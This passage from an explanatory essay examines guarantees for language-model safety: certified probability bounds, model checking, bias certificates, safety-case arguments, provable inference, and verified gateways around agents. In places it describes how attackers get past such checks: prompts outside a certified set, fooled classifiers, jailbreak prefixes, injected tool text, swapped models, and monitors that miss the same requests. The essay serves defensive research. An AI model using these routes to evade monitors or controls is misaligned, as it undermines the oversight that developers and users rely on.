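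The factor of 7.6 applies only if the verdict has to be certain. When a prompt is very risky, ordinary sampling gives nearly the same information with less computation. If seven of ten sampled responses are toxic, the 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval starts at 35%, well above the 10% threshold. At 32 tokens each, those ten responses take 320 forward passes, while BEAVER averaged 538 on this task.

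Proving that a prompt is safe is harder, because the program has to account for almost all of the probability. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and looked at cases where the reasoning on a toxic request ended in a decision to refuse. They could certify the answer as safe in 45 of 103 cases for one model and 1 of 301 for the other. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, and each may be too unlikely for the program to reach.

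A stricter tolerance reduces the unresolved probability slowly. For Qwen3-4B, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of forward passes on toxic text from 82 to 4,068, while the average unresolved probability fell only from 27% to 18%. Proving that the probability of harm is below one in a million would require resolving nearly all of the remaining 18%. The 10% threshold for "safe" is also generous, since someone who asks the same question ten times could have up to a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

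The responses were at most 16 tokens long for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. Longer responses would usually leave more probability unresolved. The bounds apply only to sampling at temperature 1, and they are certain only for the probabilities the software computed, which varied slightly between runs.

### From single prompts to a distribution

Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random, so they could also estimate the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution. Their introduction gives a lower limit of 42% for every model and task, but their detailed results support that figure only for email addresses. At 95% confidence, the smallest lower limit across models was 43% for email addresses, 27% for code and 14% for toxic text.

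These lower limits count undecided prompts as not risky, so they can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. An upper limit has to count them as risky. Qwen3-4B had 158 toxic-text prompts that were either risky or undecided, which gives an upper limit of about 58%. The true share of risky prompts for this model could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 58%.

Sampling wasn't necessary for these distributions, because each is a finite list of between 4,096 and 10,000 prompts. At the average speed that Wadhwa and colleagues measured with many prompts running at once, checking a complete list would take less than six hours per model. This would give a guaranteed bound for every prompt in the set, although many prompts would remain undecided at the 10% threshold.

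### Other ways to search the responses

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree for harmful responses. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses and compute the average difference between the model's activations on the two groups. The search favors partial responses that are both probable and close to this "harmful" direction. A misleading direction can lower the bound, but the bound remains valid because it includes only harmful responses that the search has found.

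This approach suits rare harms. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for the ingredients of an explosive, and the oracle checked for three banned terms. After about 1,000 generated tokens at temperature 1, ordinary sampling had found no violation, which showed only that the probability of one was below about 5%. The guided search proved that it was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. Harmful answers therefore exist, but the range of possible probabilities still spans five orders of magnitude.

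Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the guided search, which gives only a lower bound on harm, and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts for each combination of two models and two tasks. BEAVER certified 92 of the 200 cases as risky, and the guided search certified 51. The test used the 10% threshold, so it provides little evidence about how the methods compare on very rare harms.

Probabilistic model checking treats generation as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with known probabilities, where each state is a partial response. The 2025 method of Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb described only a restricted version of a model's output. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) removed this limitation by sending the probability of every dropped token to an "unknown" state. Adding the unknown state's probability to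 the lower bound gives a valid upper bound for the full model, as in BEAVER. The existing program PRISM then checks properties written in a formal logic.

Their first test used a four-layer model with a 53-token vocabulary that plans how to manufacture a part. Each plan had to put shaping steps before refining steps, and refining steps before finishing steps. For a version trained on half of the data, they proved that the model had at least a 90% chance of producing a correctly ordered plan for each of the 2,744 test parts. This bound holds with certainty for whole sampled responses to every prompt in the set, and they obtained it by analyzing each prompt separately.

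The method was much slower on an 87-million-parameter model that writes chemical formulas, with a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Each prompt took nearly nine minutes on a laptop-class computer, and the average chain had 13,150 states. Spieker and colleagues also warn that even if the program finds no violation among the responses it kept, the model could still produce one among those it dropped, so a safety claim has to use the upper bound.

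### Guarantees for closed models

Some statistical methods need only a model's text responses. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) used one such method, LLMCert-B, to test nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. They took prompts that differed only in the demographic group they mentioned, such as men or women, and added a random prefix. An automated detector checked whether the responses treated the groups differently. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for the probability of unbiased responses from the responses to 50 random prefixes.

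For prefixes made by mixing and altering known jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safety training), the average interval on one dataset was 80% to 96% for GPT-4 and 92% to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 50 samples, the lower limit can't exceed 0.025^(1/50), or 93%, even if every sample is unbiased, so up to 7% of prefixes could still produce bias. The detector is another source of error, since it agreed with human judgment in only 76% of cases.

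The table compares what each method covers.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Certain or statistical | What it needs from the model or filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Every suffix up to a set length, if the filter catches the original request | Certain | Labels |
| Randomized smoothing, Chen and colleagues | Every change of up to d tokens to one request, or every suffix up to a set length | Statistical | Labels for noisy copies |
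| BEAVER, Wadhwa and colleagues | All responses to one prompt, up to a set length | Certain | Next-token probabilities |
| Guided search, Nazeri and colleagues | One prompt, with a lower bound on harm only | Certain | Next-token probabilities and activations |
| Model checking, Spieker and colleagues | All responses to each listed prompt | Certain | Next-token probabilities |
| LLMCert-B, Chaudhary and colleagues | The average over a distribution of prompts | Statistical | Text responses |

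### What an average leaves out

Chaudhary and colleagues state that their certificates describe average behavior, not the worst case. If N prompts are equally likely and the average probability of harm is r, the probability for a single prompt could be as high as N × r, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a template gives 10¹⁰ prompts, and we want to show that none has more than a 1% chance of a harmful response. Using only the average, we would have to show that it is at most 10⁻¹². Even if every sampled response were harmless, this would take about 3 × 10¹² samples at 95% confidence, or 300 times the number of prompts in the set.

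One of the distributions Chaudhary and colleagues used consists of random token sequences of a fixed length. It includes every possible jailbreak of that length, even those nobody has discovered. But with a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance of drawing one particular 20-token sequence is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a harmful sequence could exist without measurably affecting the average.

The average also depends heavily on the distribution the tester chooses. Mistral-7B's average interval for unbiased responses was 92% to 100% with random prefixes, but 22% to 42% with altered jailbreaks in front of the same prompts.

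## What would a partial guarantee add to a safety case?

A guarantee over some of a model's prompts is useful if it helps someone decide whether the model is safe enough to deploy. In aerospace, rail and nuclear power, engineers support such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI. In its version, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of use is below a limit such as 0.1%, and a regulator or industry committee assesses the argument.

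### Where a certificate would enter

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Suppose a pharmacy claims that its assistant won't recommend overdoses. Its evidence might be a certificate that the probability of an overdose recommendation is at most t for every prompt in S. The argument has to explain why users can send only prompts from S, and why the quantity in the certificate measures overdose recommendations.

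Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, along with tests, expert judgment and data from use. Traditional safety cases can rely heavily on proofs because engineers write precise specifications and the components behave predictably. Developers discover many of an AI system's abilities only after training it, so its safety case relies more on statistics and comparisons. A certificate would probably add one deductive step to an argument with many uncertain ones.

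Those other steps limit how much a proof can help. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers can assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities. If the conclusion depends on the proven claim and three others, and those three have a 10%, 1% and 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one of the three is false could be as high as 12%. Replacing a test that leaves 2% doubt about the remaining claim with a flawless proof would lower the maximum total doubt only from 14% to 12%.

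Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds:

- **Inability:** The system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even after someone fine-tuned it for dangerous tasks. A certificate over prompts contributes little here, because fine-tuning changes the weights.
- **Control:** The system couldn't cause a catastrophe given the safeguards around it. A certificate could show that a filter blocks every harmful prompt in S.
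- **Trustworthiness:** The system could do harm but reliably behaves as intended. A certificate could support this directly for prompts in S, and Clymer and colleagues include formal certification in this group.
- **Deference:** Credible AI advisors judge the system to be safe. A bound on an advisor's outputs wouldn't show that its judgments are correct.

Trustworthiness arguments have to deal with what Clymer and colleagues call black swans, rare inputs that make a system misbehave catastrophically. Evaluators can easily miss these, but a certificate rules them out within S. The certificate still holds if some prompts in S become more common after release, but it gives no protection if users start sending prompts from outside S.

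### What covering part of ordinary use is worth

Let c be the share of ordinary use that falls in the certified set, q an upper bound on the failure rate inside it, and u an upper bound on the failure rate outside it. Then

overall failure rate ≤ cq + (1 − c)u.

If the proof rules out failures in a set that covers 30% of use, and the failure rate outside the set is at most 1 in 10,000, then the overall failure rate is at most 0.7 in 10,000. Over a million prompts, the proof lowers the upper bound on expected failures from 100 to 70. With the same bound outside the set, lowering the overall bound tenfold would require certifying 90% of use.

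If a failure would be catastrophic, even one may be too many. To keep the chance of any failure in a million prompts below 0.1%, a developer without a certificate would need a failure rate of about one in a billion. Certifying 30% of the prompts relaxes the requirement for the rest to about 1.4 in a billion, a rate that ordinary testing still can't establish.

The improvement also depends on a separate estimate of the failure rate outside S. Suppose testers know only that the failure rate across all use is at most 1 in 10,000. All of those failures could lie outside S, at a rate of up to 1 in 7,000 there, so the certificate wouldn't lower the overall bound.

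A certificate can, however, save some testing. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random prompts with no failures. If the certificate covers 30% of use, testers can sample prompts only from the rest and reach the same overall bound with about 21,000, saving 9,000 prompts. Running 9,000 prompts is usually cheap, but having experts judge the responses may not be.

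The reduction in risk may be even smaller. Verifiers succeed most easily when the model stays far below the threshold, so failures were probably already rare on the prompts they certify.

### Confining an attacker to the certified set

An attacker chooses the prompt, so the relevant risk is the highest probability of failure among all the prompts the system accepts. Suppose this probability is at most 0.001 inside the certified set S but could be close to 1 outside it. If the attacker can submit prompts outside S, the certificate doesn't reduce the worst case, even if S covers 99.99% of ordinary use.

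The certificate helps if software rejects every prompt outside S. For a template, ordinary code can check the fixed text and confirm that each slot's value is on a list. It should check the exact tokens that the model will receive, since the proof covers token sequences.

Checking every prompt is feasible for some narrow products. If a support tool's customers choose one of 200 products, one of 50 problems and one of 30 languages from menus, the model can receive only 300,000 prompts. At a thousand runs a second, checking a next-token score for all of them would take five minutes. Bounding whole responses at two minutes per prompt, roughly BEAVER's speed on some tasks, would take 10,000 hours, or about four days on 100 machines. Some prompts would probably remain undecided.

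One open field can make the set much larger. An eight-digit order number has 100 million possible values, so including it would turn the 300,000 prompts into 30 trillion. The developer can avoid this by having ordinary software look up the order and give the model one of a few statuses, such as "shipped" or "delayed". The software can also keep a customer's name out of the prompt by inserting it into the finished reply.

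A product can accept free text and still keep the language model's input in S. A separate classifier maps the customer's message to the closest of the 300,000 prompts, and the language model receives only that prompt. If an attacker fools the classifier, the customer may get an irrelevant answer, but the language model's input is still in S. However, the model never receives any detail for which the menus have no option, and handling such details is often the reason for using a language model.

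Many products narrow enough for this kind of confinement also have few enough prompts to test one by one. A verifier that analyzes a model's weights would be most useful for prompt sets that software can enforce but that are too large to test exhaustively, such as templates with several slots. Verifiers have not yet produced useful bounds for large language models over such sets.

The company that builds a product often did not train the model it uses. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) explores this situation with a fictional robot maker, RobotCorp, that wants to use another company's AI. RobotCorp needs a safety justification for its own product. It can reuse an existing justification for the AI component and add its own safeguards where that justification leaves concerns. The paper examines whether RobotCorp could use Google DeepMind's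 argument about scheming in this way.

A model supplier could give a robot maker a certificate on similar terms. The supplier would prove a bound for every prompt in S, and the robot maker would show that its software sends only prompts from S. If the robot later started adding descriptions of what its camera sees to its prompts, the supplier's proof would still be correct but might no longer cover the product.

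### Does the specification capture harm?

Even with every input confined to S, the safety case has to argue that the certified quantity represents harm well enough. If the quantity comes from a classifier that labels responses, then

probability of harm ≤ certified bound + probability of harm that the classifier misses.

With a certified bound of 0.1% and a 2% chance of a harmful response that the classifier misses, the total chance of a harmful response could be 2.1%. A better proof can reduce only the 0.1%. If the certificate bounds an internal feature instead, the safety case also needs tests showing that the feature tracks behavior.

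Some harms don't appear in any single response. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to break down the broad claim that a system won't cause a catastrophe into claims about specific outcomes, such as that it won't develop weapons of mass destruction. A person working on such a weapon might ask 20 technical questions, each with an answer that looks harmless by itself. A certificate could correctly bound every answer without bounding how much the answers together help that person build the weapon.

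### Is the certified model the one in service?

A proof about one set of weights may not apply to the next version. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on models that another company can update without notice, which undermines the usual assumption that the approved configuration stays fixed. A routing service might also substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might change the replies.

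Provable inference addresses this problem. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, and then attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a prototype called FlashProve. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a type of proof that lets someone check a computation without seeing its private data, in this case the weights.

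Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor |
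| Sending the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Total graphics processor time, compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much on average, 94 times at the heaviest load |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

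Proving every reply would still take far too much computation for most services, but a client could request proofs for a random sample after receiving the replies. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the computation. Suppose a router swaps the model for 1% of a million replies. A thousand random checks would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing every swap. If an attacker changed just one of the million replies, the checks would miss it 99.9% of the time.

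Sampling can also make each check faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of the whole computation and then reveals randomly chosen parts of it. On an image classifier and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this reduced proving times from minutes to milliseconds. However, the check can miss a false step that the sample doesn't include.

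A safety certificate applies to a served reply only if the safety proof and the proof of how the reply was computed cover the same computation. Matching weights aren't enough if the safety proof doesn't account for the number format and rounding that the service uses.

The FlashProve team proved the protocol's soundness in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean. The faster C++ verifier agreed with it on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so people still have to check the Lean statements by hand.

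Provable inference would also help outside evaluators, who currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use, though it doesn't show that the model is safe. After an update, a provider could commit to new weights in under an hour, but would need a new safety certificate, which might take much longer. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case holds and revoke approval if new evidence invalidates the case. A changed commitment would be an easy trigger for such a review.

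### Conversations and tools

In a chat, the prompt usually includes everything said so far. Even if users must pick each message from a menu of 1,000, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of five messages, not counting the model's replies. The developer can avoid this growth by discarding the conversation after each turn and building the next prompt from a form. If every turn uses a prompt from S and has a failure probability of at most q, the probability of a failure in five turns is at most 5q.

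Tools make it harder to keep prompts inside the set S because other people can write the text that a tool returns. When an assistant reads a web page, the page becomes part of the prompt, so S would have to include prompts with any text the page might contain. A tool that returns only a number within a fixed range or an item from a short list is much easier to cover.

Tools also change what counts as harm. A command to delete a folder may be routine or disastrous depending on what the folder contains, so a bound on the command's text can't establish whether running it is safe. The last step in Clymer and colleagues' method covers harms that arise when several systems interact, such as when one AI agent writes instructions that another follows. Certifying each agent separately would not cover these harms unless each agent's prompt set included everything the other could write.

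### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a way to prove claims about an AI system's effects on the world. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is accurate. A threshold claim over prompts needs no world model because it concerns only what a computer calculates, but for the same reason it does not cover what happens after someone acts on the output.

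A robot arm shows both the appeal and the difficulty. Suppose that, in the world model, the arm moves at no more than 2 meters per second and stops within 0.1 seconds of a command. It can then travel at most 0.2 meters while stopping, so a controller that always orders a stop 0.3 meters before a safety line will keep the arm behind the line, whatever AI is planning its movements. But if worn brakes double the stopping time, the proof is still valid but its assumption about stopping time is false, and the arm can travel 0.4 meters and cross the line.

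*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond the physical models that structural engineers use to estimate tolerances in bridges and buildings, because it adds a formal safety specification from which researchers hope to get very strong guarantees. The objection is strongest for open-ended harms. Engineers can measure how quickly a brake stops a mechanical arm, but nobody has an accurate model of how millions of people will use a chatbot's answers.

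In a reply to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a supporter of provable safety expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and thought this would make many safety applications possible. Advances in AI-written proofs have largely supported the first prediction and weaken the objection that proofs take too much expert work. But they don't make it easier to find out whether a world model is accurate.

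*Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, from the British public research funder ARIA, envisions control systems for physical equipment with quantitative guarantees that they will work correctly and fail safely. ARIA's programme funds much of this work in Britain, including both long-term theory and teams that apply current methods to real problems. Physical control systems suit the approach better than chatbots do because their designers can often state and measure the relevant limits.

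*Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a keynote at the programming languages conference PLDI in June, challenged the view that formal methods are too rigid for language models or don't scale to them. It presented methods for certifying properties such as secure code generation, with stronger guarantees about unseen cases than benchmarks or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) can give. Statistical guarantees of this kind still don't cover prompts that an attacker selects.

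The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) groups research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It recommends defense in depth, or using several layers of protection. Under this approach, a partial guarantee can be useful even if it isn't enough by itself.

How much protection an extra layer adds depends on whether it misses the same requests as the other layers. If a filter and a monitor each miss 1% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, only 1 in 10,000 harmful requests gets past both. If both miss the same disguised requests, 1% still get through, and an attacker will look for those requests. A certified layer's bound holds within its prompt set no matter how the other layers fail.

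### Proving properties of the surrounding software

Developers can also verify the ordinary software around a model. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

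The proofs cover 239 entry points, small programs that developers normally use to test a library with random inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they guarantee that each program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux and doesn't cover whether the output is correct.

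There are about 10 to the power of 154 million possible inputs of that size, compared with 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of up to 100 tokens. The proofs are still possible because programmers structure code in ways that people can reason about. If a program reads item i from a list only after checking that i is less than the list's length, a short proof shows that it never reads past the end, whatever the value of i. A language model's weights contain no such explicit check for harmful output.

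The same kind of proof could cover software that contains an AI agent. Suppose an agent sends email through a gateway program that checks every recipient against an approved list. A proof that the gateway never sends to anyone else can treat the agent's output as an arbitrary string, so it holds for every prompt, conversation and jailbreak, and even if someone replaces the model's weights, provided the agent has no other way to send messages. Such a proof supports what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument.

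| What someone proves | What the proof guarantees | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold claim for the model | The quantity stays at or below t for every prompt in S | Other prompts, and harms the quantity misses |
| An input gate | The model receives only prompts in S | What the model does with those prompts |
| A gateway for actions | The agent takes only permitted actions | Harmful uses of permitted actions |
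| Provable inference | The committed weights produced the reply | Whether the reply is safe |

Verified software can also protect the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities to defend AI models against attacks by the most capable states. The design divides the system into separate parts that communicate through formally verified protocols, and it uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. If it works as intended, the design would make it harder to steal a model or secretly alter the version that developers have certified.

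For agents that act through software, verifying the gateway currently provides much more assurance for the effort than verifying the model. The technique already works on real code, and its guarantees cover every prompt and still hold when the developer updates the model. A gateway gives less protection when the text itself is harmful. A chatbot is allowed to send text to its user, so a gateway that checks only where the text goes will let through a recipe for a poison.
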